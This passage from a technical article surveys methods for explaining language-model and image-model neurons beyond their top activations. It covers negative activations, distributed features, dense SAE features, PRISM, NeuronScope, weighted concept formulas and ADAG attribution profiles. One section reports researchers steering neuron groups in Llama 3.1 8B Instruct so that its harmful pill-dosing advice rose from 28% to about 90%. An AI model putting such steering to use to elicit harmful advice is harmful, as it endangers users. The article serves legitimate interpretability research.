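Some of that difference is expected, because moving a value from −0.2 to 0.2 changes it twice as much as moving it to zero. If the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) grew with the square of the change, reversing the sign would add four times as much loss as zeroing. It added more than eight times as much (5.9 against 0.7). So the size of the change may not fully explain the damage, though a large enough change can also make a network break down abruptly.

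Zeroing the positive gate inputs of the selected neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative ones, so the positive side seems to carry more of the information, even in neurons the researchers chose for their unusual distributions.

To see what the negative values distinguish, the researchers examined Pythia 1.4B, an older open model that uses GELU without a gate. They sampled random pairs of tokens and looked for pairs whose inputs to a neuron were similar but whose values before the nonlinearity were very different. For neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer, most of the top ten pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both values were negative. GELU turns the more negative value into almost zero but leaves the other clearly below zero, so later layers can still use the difference between the two tokens. Other neurons in the layer separate "and", numbers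 or punctuation from other tokens.

A list of this neuron's highest activations would miss such a distinction, because both tokens' activations are below zero. A list of its most negative activations would include only tokens that give the neuron a less negative input, and most of those activations would be close to the minimum of −0.17.

It is less clear how often this happens in Llama, where the most widely separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative value. Layers with more pairs of negative values lost more grammatical accuracy after the ablation, but the researchers treat this correlation as only suggestive because zeroing negative values necessarily erases any difference between them. They also don't compare these distinctions with the neurons' top exemplars, so the small negative values could represent a different concept from the large positive ones or the lower end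 of the same scale.

### A small part in a wider pattern

A model can also use a pattern that no single neuron represents clearly. Suppose each of a hundred neurons has an average activation 0.2 standard deviations higher when a text is sarcastic. Apart from this shift, their activations are normally distributed and independent.

One such neuron is almost useless for detecting sarcasm. If half the texts are sarcastic, the best cut-off on its activation gives the right answer 54% of the time. Adding up all hundred activations makes the shift a hundred times larger but the random variation only ten times larger. The sum is therefore two standard deviations higher on sarcastic texts, and a cut-off on it is right 84% of the time. A neuron in a later layer can easily do this addition because its inputs are weighted sums of the residual stream.

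None of the hundred neurons would look like a sarcasm neuron. On sarcastic text, each neuron's typical activation would be at its 58th percentile. If 1% of the corpus were sarcastic, only about 1.7% of the text in each neuron's top percentile would be sarcastic, and an explainer that read twenty exemplars would probably see no sarcasm. Even if every description based on these exemplars were accurate, together they would still leave out sarcasm.

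Experiments on groups of neurons are consistent with this kind of pattern but don't establish it. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues sorted the influential neurons for the state-capital questions into 64 groups. On the question about Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a single group to zero usually had little effect, but zeroing a group associated with capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas", and zeroing a group associated with Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

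The groups that had little effect may be part of a pattern that spans several groups, be redundant, or do something unrelated to the choice between cities.

In a second experiment in the same paper, groups of neurons had a much larger effect on behaviour. In the prompt, an impatient user has five pills left over and has forgotten which to take next. Without intervention, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. When Arora and colleagues zeroed a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills", that rate rose to 88%, although the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of another group of 23 neurons, which responds to the word "ridiculous", raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%.

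These results show that groups of a dozen or more neurons can control an answer, but one or two neurons in each group might account for nearly all of the effect. To show that control is spread across the group, one would also have to show that no single neuron has much effect. To show that ordinary activations are involved, one would need the quantiles of those activations.

### Neurons that are always on

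Arora and colleagues removed twelve neurons by hand from their circuits for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, and didn't seem to provide useful information about any particular task. Arora and colleagues describe them as always activated. Each is in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 23.

The paper doesn't give these neurons' individual attributions, but a neuron entered a circuit only if its attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. The zero baseline and the use of a sum both favour such neurons.

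In the subject–verb agreement test, where a constant activation cancels out, none of the twelve appears in the unfiltered list of top neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". We would expect this if these neurons are mainly offsets.

But a neuron that is always on can still carry information in how far its activation rises or falls. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It studied SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Researchers had suspected that such features were by-products of SAE training.

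To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the dense features' directions from the model's layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's own activations, though this experiment alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

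Many of the dense features track properties relevant to almost every token. Some track how far the token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Others raise or lower the scores of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. One of these is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose scores it affects most begin with R.

Top examples could easily hide the role of a feature that tracks position. Its strongest activations might all fall near the start of a paragraph, in texts about unrelated subjects. An explainer looking for a common theme in the words would find none or describe a coincidence.

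Another group of dense features affects how certain the model is. These features lie mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on any token's logit, but they can change the size of the residual stream. The model divides the stream by its size before it computes the logits, so a larger stream makes the differences between logits smaller. For example, a token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as likely, but only about 7 times as likely if the difference shrinks to 2.

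When Sun and colleagues removed some of these features, the model's uncertainty changed much more than when they removed random ones. The effect became much smaller when they held the divisor fixed, which supports this mechanism. (RelP also holds the divisor fixed, so it would give a neuron little credit for an effect of this kind. The twelve excluded neurons must owe their high RelP scores to something else.)

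Many dense features come in pairs that represent opposite directions along one line, because an SAE feature can't be negative. A gated neuron could represent both directions with its two signs. The hardest dense features to describe are those whose meaning seems to depend on the text. For example, one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the casino's search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

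Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by pushing the model's activations towards one feature or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled more. For the eleven pairs that responded best to this steering, its judgement was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the text being continued, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since a continuation usually resembles the text it continues. The features' meaning may change with the text, but the researchers say the features could instead represent a general property that is hard to interpret. If the meaning does change, no fixed list of exemplars could capture it.

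We don't yet know whether the twelve Llama neurons do anything similar. One could check whether their small variations around the mean follow the token's position or the model's certainty. If they do, leaving the neurons out of a circuit about Texas was reasonable, but describing them as mere offsets would be wrong.

### Noise

"Noise" here means variation with no pattern that would help explain the output, not randomness in the network. For example, superposition can leave a neuron with a small, arbitrary activation on unrelated text. If the gradient is large, that activation will still contribute to the output. Ablation would confirm the contribution, but the neuron would not be responding to any meaningful pattern in the text.

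One can test whether a neuron's lower or negative activations reflect a concept by changing the input in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a question. If neuron A's contribution changes from 0.4 to −0.1 with one rewording and to 0.7 with another, there is little to explain. A contribution that stays the same could still come from a constant offset, so the test must also include inputs where the supposed concept is absent.

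The closest published check used the addition task. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by how often its attribution was higher on a sum ending in a given digit than on one ending in a different digit. An unrelated neuron should score about 50%. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 90% or more, or 10% or less.

They then ran the same search on properties that the model has little reason to compute, such as the remainder after dividing the sum by 3 or 7. For 3, 7 and 9, every neuron scored between 40% and 60%. The strong results for final digits are therefore unlikely to have arisen by chance from searching so many neurons. Those neurons' contributions follow a pattern across thousands of problems, so they can't be noise.

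The pill experiment provides similar evidence for groups of neurons. Across more than 150 variants of the prompt, the rate of harmful advice correlated with the attribution of the 13-neuron "pills" group at −0.70 and with that of the "ridiculous" group at 0.71.

Both checks concern neurons or groups that stood out, so some of the many others that pass an attribution threshold on a single prompt may still be noise. Noise probably matters most when two answers are almost tied, because even a small arbitrary contribution can then decide between them.

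## Can an explanation cover a neuron's whole range of activation?

Researchers have tried to explain more of what a neuron does by showing the explainer excerpts from several activation levels, by writing several descriptions of the same neuron, and by predicting its activation from a weighted sum of concepts. These methods can give very different accounts of one neuron. A simpler version of the invented neuron that responds to scripture and decimals illustrates this.

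Suppose the neuron's activation is about 8 on the 1% of excerpts that quote scripture, about 1 on the 20% that contain decimal numbers, and zero on the rest, with no excerpt containing both. If the gradient is constant, decimals account for 71% of the neuron's total effect relative to zero, and scripture for 29%. But the top percentile of activations contains only scripture, so the top exemplars would again suggest "Bible verses".

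### Excerpts from several activation levels

Bricken and colleagues had already given their explainer 49 examples from different parts of each SAE feature's activation range. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether this helps, using SAE features of GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. It compared explanations built from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples; random picks from the top 200; random picks from all the examples that activated the feature; and a mix of 20 picks from each of those two pools. For GPT-2, explanations built from top examples were too narrow and did worse across the whole range than explanations built from random examples.

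*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), a larger study from the same group, repeated the comparison on more than 500 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. A language model then used the explanation to pick out excerpts that activate the feature (detection) or excerpts with the right tokens marked (fuzzing). A third score compared the explanation's similarity to activating excerpts with its similarity to other excerpts. The test used 100 excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. The table gives the median scores. Guessing would score about 0.5.

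| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random activating excerpts | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the range | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random sampling did about as well as taking equal numbers of examples from each tenth, probably because a random sample of 40 already includes about four from each. Both did slightly better than top activations on detection and fuzzing. The gain of 0.04 on fuzzing is about what Paulo and colleagues got from showing the explainer 40 excerpts instead of 10. Top activations did best on similarity.

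Explanations built from top activations were better at recognising text that doesn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the text that activates it weakly, a trade-off the medians don't show. For every scheme, accuracy fell as activations got weaker, though less steeply when the explainer had seen weak examples.

The test also favours broad sampling, because it gives every tenth of the range the same weight. EleutherAI remarked about its own results that better scores are to be expected when the explainer sees examples from the same distribution as the test. If a feature's nonzero activations are exponentially distributed, the top tenth accounts for a third of the total activation. A test weighted by activation would therefore be more favourable to explanations built from top examples than this one is.

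The choice of examples can make a large difference for individual features. Given the top examples of one feature, the explainer wrote that the feature responds to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote that the feature also responds to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series, which suggested a string of letters rather than a concept. Detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

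For another feature, top examples alone worked better. From them, the explainer wrote a clear description about food, often leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. When it was given examples from the whole range, it wrote something vague about words near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 0.54. If excerpts with weak activations have little in common, including them can keep the explainer from finding a pattern.

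This problem should be worse for neurons, because most of these SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of tokens, while a neuron's whole range includes nearly every token in the corpus. For the invented neuron, 40 excerpts would contain, on average:

| Choice of the 40 excerpts | Scripture | Decimals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Four from each tenth of the corpus | 0.4 | 8 | 31.6 |
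| Four from each tenth of the excerpts with nonzero activation | 1.9 | 38.1 | 0 |
| 20 from the top, 20 at random from those with nonzero activation | 21 | 19 | 0 |

Sampling evenly across the corpus draws most excerpts from text where the neuron is inactive, and includes no scripture about two times in three. An explainer might notice the decimals in the eight excerpts that contain them, or it might find no pattern. The mixture works best here, but it requires knowing where the neuron is active. The invented neuron's activation is exactly zero on most text, but a real gated neuron's almost never is, so researchers would have to choose a cut-off for counting it as active.

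Paulo and colleagues scored explanations of some neurons, counting a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 or the 256 most active neurons there. For Gemma 2 9B, median detection accuracy was 0.59 with the top-32 cut-off and 0.57 with the top-256 cut-off, compared with 0.74 for SAE features. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.53 with either cut-off, hardly better than a random explanation. These results are discouraging for attempts to summarise a neuron's wider activity in one short description. But the cut-offs compare neurons with one another, so they don't separate a neuron's strong activations from its ordinary ones.

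Broader sampling adds almost nothing to the cost of the explanations, since the explainer reads the same number of excerpts. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features costs \$200. Collecting the excerpts takes slightly more work, because a program must estimate the neuron's quantiles before it can assign each activation to a part of the range.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

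If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a single description has to be either vague or incomplete. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, present a system that writes a separate description for each thing. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the excerpts with the neuron's highest activations and drafts explanations that include every plausible pattern.
2. GPT-4o splits the drafts into statements that each contain one condition, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
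3. A clustering algorithm groups statements with similar meanings and keeps the most central one in each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these up to five times, with eight candidates per round. A simulator predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the system keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations on held-out excerpts.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. They got about five descriptions per neuron for Llama and between two and three for the others. Rewriting raised the average correlation in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. They compared these scores only with their own system's scores without the rewriting step. They also compared their descriptions with ones made by Choi and colleagues' method, but they gave only examples,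 without scores.

In one of these examples, the older method describes a layer-5 neuron as responding to the names of certain US cities, including Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater. NeuronScope gives it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. The broadest description might well fit the neuron's weaker activations, but NeuronScope provides no evidence for this because it drafts every description from the neuron's highest activations.

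The rewriting step doesn't fix this. Liu and colleagues define a neuron's behaviour by the text that produces large activations, and each rewrite is meant to predict activations on held-out excerpts of that kind. Rewriting can even make a description narrower. For example, one of the final descriptions for a layer-10 neuron seems to describe a single excerpt. In that description, the neuron activates when "combo" refers to pairing "rabadon and void staff", two items in the video game League of Legends.

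A pattern that appears in a draft can also be missing from the final descriptions. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, the first draft is about calculation and computation. Splitting the drafts gives 16 statements, two of which are about calculation. The six final descriptions are all about code and comments, and none mentions calculation.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) use a wider range of activations. They rank 512-token excerpts by the neuron's mean activation and take 1,000, spread evenly over the top percentile. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group from the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activations. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but the descriptions of it covered quantities,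 personal experiences and indefinite articles.

A thousand excerpts from the top percentile represent that percentile far better than twenty exemplars do, so PRISM could find a second meaning that appears just below the most extreme values. But it can't find one that appears only below the 99th percentile. For the invented neuron, all 1,000 excerpts would quote scripture, and the five descriptions would cover psalms, gospels and so on, but none would mention decimals. PRISM also ignores negative activations.

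(Ranking by the mean does let in some ordinary activations. If a neuron's activation is 8 on one token of a 512-token excerpt and zero on the others, its mean is 0.016. An excerpt on which its activation is 0.05 throughout would rank higher.)

To score a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write texts that fit it, then measured how often such a text activated the neuron more than a random text did. For 60 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single description by Bills and colleagues. This comparison favors PRISM, because the best of five will usually beat a single attempt. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons five descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of those scored 0.65. PRISM's average description also scored 0.65, close to the score for Bills and colleagues, so its advantage comes from having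 at least one good description among the five. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PRISM's best description scored 0.71 and its average description scored 0.52.

An appendix reports running PRISM separately on each quarter of the GPT-2 XL neurons' activation range. This is the most direct attempt to describe the lower activations of language-model neurons.

| Part of the range | Best of five | Average of five |
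|---|---|---|
| Top percentile | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Three lower quarters | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Descriptions from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Kopf and colleagues conclude that stronger activations give better descriptions. But Gemini read only the 20 highest excerpts in each group, so widening the range from the top 1% to the top 25% may have changed little about the text it read. The result for the top quarter therefore doesn't show that activations at the 80th percentile are as easy to describe as those at the 99th.

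The scores for the lower quarters are harder to interpret, because the test gives higher scores to descriptions of text that activates the neuron more than usual. A perfect description of the lowest quarter should score no higher than 0.25, since at least three quarters of ordinary text would activate the neuron more. The actual average was 0.53, about the same as for descriptions taken from other neurons. That is too high for accurate descriptions, so the descriptions of the lowest quarter probably fail. For the quarter just above the median, an accurate description should score between 0.5 and 0.75, so the average of about 0.55 there is compatible with either success or failure.

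Both systems need much more computation than generating a single description does. PRISM takes about nine minutes per neuron on one high-end GPU, so covering every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take that GPU nearly eight years. NeuronScope may have to score 200 candidates for a Llama neuron with five descriptions.

An explainer can also write its own test inputs, so that it isn't limited to the extreme examples in a corpus. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts designed as controls. The paper reports better explanations than a single attempt gives, both for Gemma 2 models and for MLP neurons in models whose weights are mostly zero. Such an agent could help explain what a neuron does at ordinary activations if it has to predict the activation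 on prompts that resemble the input under study. If it counts a strong activation as success, it will describe the top of the range again.

### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron with a formula instead of a sentence. The predicted activation on an input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present and $w_i$ is its weight. The invented neuron would be $8 \cdot P(\text{scripture}) + 1 \cdot P(\text{decimals})$. This describes both ends of its range at once, and the weights show which concept belongs to which end.

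The method starts from a list of candidate concepts and a large set of images. One version uses the images' labels to decide which concepts are present in each image. The other uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, and chooses from 8,438 concepts. Oikarinen and Weng then fit the concepts' weights to the neuron's activations on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The fit uses images from the neuron's whole range of activation, in the proportions in which they occur.

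This still leaves too many concepts, so a search builds a shorter formula. At each step it tries the ten unused concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that most raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It stops at ten concepts, or when no concept would raise the correlation by more than 0.02.

To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng had a second, larger SigLIP model predict activations on new images. They compared the results with those of MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, three methods that give each neuron a single description. Network Dissection matches a neuron's strongest responses to labelled parts of images. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations in a late layer of each model.

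| Image model | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum (labels) | Weighted sum (SigLIP) | Concepts per neuron (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

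The SigLIP version scores at least about twice as high as the best single description, and the label version at least one and a half times as high. Fitting to the whole range probably helps in itself, apart from making the explanations longer, because the SigLIP formulas for the ViT models average fewer than two concepts and still at least double CLIP-Dissect's score. The similarity between the two SigLIP models somewhat inflates the last set of scores. With a simulator from another family, the correlation for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still the highest.

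Neuron 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 closely resembles the invented one. Its highest activations are on snow scenes, and its formula begins with snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). At lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals, which the single-description methods miss. Oikarinen and Weng also plotted what share of the images at each activation level belongs to each class, which is better evidence that the neuron responds to different concepts at different strengths than a change of label between ranges would be. The two roles may not be fully separate, though, since many pictures of sleds also show dogs.

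Formulas can also include a constant, which suits neurons with a standing offset. One published formula assigns 2.45 to decapod crustaceans and 1.30 to wind instruments, with a constant of 0.47.

A common objection to explanations that cover the whole range is that they are too long. Oikarinen and Weng raise it against La Rosa's method, which can use 15 concepts per neuron, three for each of five ranges. Their own formulas for ResNet-50 average fewer than five concepts. The formulas are also quick to compute, taking about four seconds per neuron, plus half an hour to run SigLIP over the images once.

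However, most of what the neurons do remains unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the activations inside ResNet-50 with the predicted ones and checked how well this preserved the network's outputs. On a scale where the neuron's mean scores 0 and its true activations score 1, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and the best single-description method scored 0.02. The researchers think much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple explanation.

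Fitting to the whole range also doesn't weight activations by their effect on the output. The method minimises squared errors, which gives large activations more weight. For the invented neuron, the formula "scripture" alone has a correlation of 0.89 with the true activation, even though decimals account for 71% of the effect. The search would still add decimals, because they raise the correlation by 0.11. But if the activation on decimals were 0.4 instead of 1, they would account for half of the effect and raise the correlation by slightly less than 0.02, so the search would stop at scripture. It would also leave sarcasm out of the formula for all hundred neurons in the earlier example, because sarcasm accounts for about 0.04% of each neuron's variance.

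Oikarinen and Weng tested the method only on image models. Applying it to a language model would require a list of concepts that covers grammar, formatting and position as well as subject matter, and a model that can judge each concept at every token. Explaining gated neurons would also require concepts with negative weights, but the search looks only at those with the highest weights. Running the search again on the activations with their signs reversed could find the negative ones.

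### Excerpts in proportion to contribution

Top exemplars leave out most of a neuron's effect, and uniform sampling spends most of its excerpts where the neuron does little. A natural compromise, offered here as a proposal, is to choose excerpts in proportion to how much the neuron contributes on them. An excerpt $x$ would have a probability of selection

$$p(x) \propto |c(x)|$$

where $c(x)$ is the neuron's contribution, for example to the logit of the token that actually comes next. With a baseline of zero, 40 excerpts for the invented neuron would include about 29 with decimals and 11 with scripture. The explainer would see both concepts, roughly in proportion to their effect, and nobody would have to choose an activation cut-off.

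A program could collect these excerpts almost as easily as it collects top exemplars. For each excerpt, it draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes $u^{1/|c(x)|}$, then keeps the 40 excerpts with the highest results. A large contribution brings the result close to 1, so excerpts with large contributions usually stay on the list, but those with smaller contributions can too. The main extra computation is a backward pass per excerpt.

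The choice of baseline again makes a large difference. If the baseline is the mean, half of the 40 excerpts would come from text on which the invented neuron is inactive, because half of any neuron's total deviation from its mean comes from activations below the mean. One could show these excerpts to the explainer as a separate group, so that it can check whether the pattern it found is absent from them.

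More seriously, many small side effects can crowd out a neuron's main function. For the snowmobile channel described earlier, 83% of the absolute effect came from other images, on which the channel had no useful function. If images were chosen in proportion to the size of the channel's contribution, about 33 of 40 would not help the explainer. Using the square of the contribution would reduce this to about eight. For the invented neuron, squaring would give about 30 excerpts with scripture and 10 with decimals, still enough to show both.

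Real neurons may be harder to explain than the invented one. If one divided 40 images among parts of the activation range according to the average effects that Oikarinen and Weng measured in ResNet-50, about four would come from the top 2%, eight or nine from the rest of the top tenth, 18 from between the median and the 90th percentile, and nine from below the median. The explainer might find nothing in common among the 27 images below the 90th percentile. To keep them from obscuring a clear pattern at the top, one could cluster the examples first, as PRISM does, and describe each group separately. One could then report each group's share of the total contribution, including groups in which the explainer found no pattern. The entry for the invented neuron would list "decimal numbers, 71%" and then "Bible verses, 29%".

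## Can a neuron be described by its effect instead of by when it fires most?

Excerpts chosen in proportion to a neuron's contribution only show when the neuron matters. To describe what it does, one can look at its output. The neuron adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_i$ is a fixed vector, so an activation of 0.4 moves the stream in the same direction as an activation of 8, but less far. A description of that direction therefore applies at any activation level, although it has to be reversed for negative activations. The consequences can still vary from text to text, because later layers may respond differently to the same change.

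### The tokens a neuron promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to describe a neuron by its effect on the model's output. The first, which takes less computation, multiplies the neuron's output direction by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a language model writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This method needs no corpus, but it doesn't account for what later layers do with the neuron's output. The second method includes those later effects by holding the neuron at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts. The description is then built from the tokens whose logits change most.

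The tokens a feature promotes can reveal a role that its top examples don't. One feature's top examples are about bidding and competition in business, but it promotes forms of the word "war". Together, these suggest that the feature helps complete phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five activate it more on average. In the output test, the model under study continues prompts such as "I think that" while the researchers amplify either the described feature or one of two random features. A judge then picks which of the three sets of continuations fits the description, so guessing would score 33%. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test.

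| Source of the description | SAE features of Gemma 2 2B (residual stream): input | Output | Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top exemplars | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Choi and colleagues' published descriptions | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Promoted tokens | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Logit changes when amplified | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three kinds of data in one prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
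| All three descriptions joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

For the SAE features, combining all three sources worked better on both tests than using any one source. One reason is that a description based only on a feature's inputs, or only on its outputs, lacks information that one of the tests requires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that length may also help, because a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature.

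For the Llama neurons, combining sources didn't give the best score on either test. Choi and colleagues' descriptions did best on the input test, and promoted tokens did best on the output test, though the promoted tokens' lead over the combined descriptions is within the margin of error. The descriptions from top exemplars barely beat guessing on the output test, so a reader learns little from them about how the neuron affects the model's output.

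But even the best source scored only 45.8% for neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think MLP layers may be hard to steer because each changes the residual stream only gradually. A low score can therefore mean that amplifying the neuron had no visible effect on the continuations, however good its description was. The researchers also increased the amplification until the model's predictions changed by a fixed amount, which could push a neuron far outside its usual range. The test measures the neuron's effect at that amplified level, which is the same kind of effect it has at an ordinary activation only if later layers respond roughly linearly.

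Some neurons can't be described by a list of the tokens they promote. A neuron that tracks position in a paragraph may not promote any particular words, and one that changes the model's certainty may have almost no direct effect on any logit. These lists also describe neurons in early layers less well, because their outputs go through the most later processing.

### Attribution profiles

A neuron's list of promoted tokens is the same for every prompt, so it can't show why the neuron contributed to a particular answer. ADAG, the system by Arora and colleagues, measures what makes each neuron fire and what its firing affects in the prompts under study. They argue that both top exemplars and promoted tokens suffer from "locality bias", the assumption that what happens at the token where a neuron fires is enough to describe the neuron. A neuron could fire on "Dallas" partly because of a word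 much earlier in the prompt, and could mainly affect a word much later.

ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile, made of two lists of numbers for each prompt:

$$\text{input attribution}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output contribution}_j = a \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_j}{\partial a}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ when it enters the model. The first list shows how much of the activation comes from each token of the prompt. The second shows how much the neuron adds to each of the most likely next tokens (usually five). These can include tokens the model doesn't write. The gradients come from RelP.

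Suppose neuron A has an activation of 0.4 on "Dallas" in the question about the state capital. Its input attribution might be 0.3 for "Dallas" and 0.1 for "state", and its output contribution might be 1.0 for "Austin" and −0.2 for "Houston". We could then describe the neuron as raising the model's score for "Austin" in response to "Dallas", without knowing whether 0.4 is high or low for this neuron.

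Arora and colleagues tested whether locality bias matters in practice, using 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They collected 20 top exemplars for each polarity from 1,000 web documents and measured how much of the input attribution went to the eight preceding tokens. This local context explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and it explained less and less in later layers. Effects can also be distant. In layer 0, for example, the most influential neuron is usually at an earlier position than the output.

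The input measurement used top exemplars, so it doesn't show whether ordinary activations depend on distant text as much. It also leaves out the token that marks the start of every text. In later layers, this token receives most of the attribution, probably because attention heads default to it when they have nothing else to attend to. ADAG excludes it everywhere, so the profile of a late neuron may account for less than half of its activation. Much of the rest could be a constant offset, since the start token is the same in every prompt.

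### Grouping neurons by what they do

ADAG describes groups of neurons instead of single ones. For each pair of neurons and each prompt on which both passed the attribution threshold, it computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions, $u$, and of their output contributions, $v$. It sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

If $u$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" count as unrelated if one raises the logit of "Austin" and the other lowers it. ADAG averages these scores over prompts, then uses a standard clustering method to divide the neurons into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups.

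Cosine similarity compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their size. A neuron with a weak activation can therefore join a group of neurons that respond far more strongly, as long as its profile has a similar shape. Size does matter when ADAG averages the profiles within a group. If one neuron's activation is 6 and another's is 0.4, the first provides 94% of their combined input attribution. This does little harm when the profiles are alike, but they often aren't very alike. The 64 groups for the capitals questions scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well separated the groups are.

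No two neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every logit, whereas 10% to 23% of pairs did with simpler clustering methods.

Each group gets one description of its input attributions and one of its output contributions. The input attributions are one number per token, like activations, so Arora and colleagues could reuse the explainer and simulator that Choi and colleagues trained. For the output contributions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote descriptions based on the prompts and the group's effect on each candidate token, scaled from −10 to 10. A simulator then predicted the effects from each description alone, and Arora and colleagues kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real values.

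The automatic descriptions were compared with an expert's on eight groups that people had assembled by hand for the Dallas question. For input attributions, the average correlation was 0.77 for the automatic descriptions and 0.78 for the expert's. For output contributions, it was 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. The automatic scores are the best of 20 attempts and cover all the prompts, including those the explainer had read. They show that a short description can summarise a group's role on these prompts, but not that it would hold on others.

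The groups that ADAG forms by itself, including those that affected harmful medical advice, vary in quality. One responds to the word "capital" and promotes the first words of capital cities' names. Removing it made the model answer with the state's name on both the Dallas question and one about California, so its description holds for at least some of the dataset. Other descriptions are garbled, such as an input description for a group about Iowa that mentions "Rapids" in relation to New York City.

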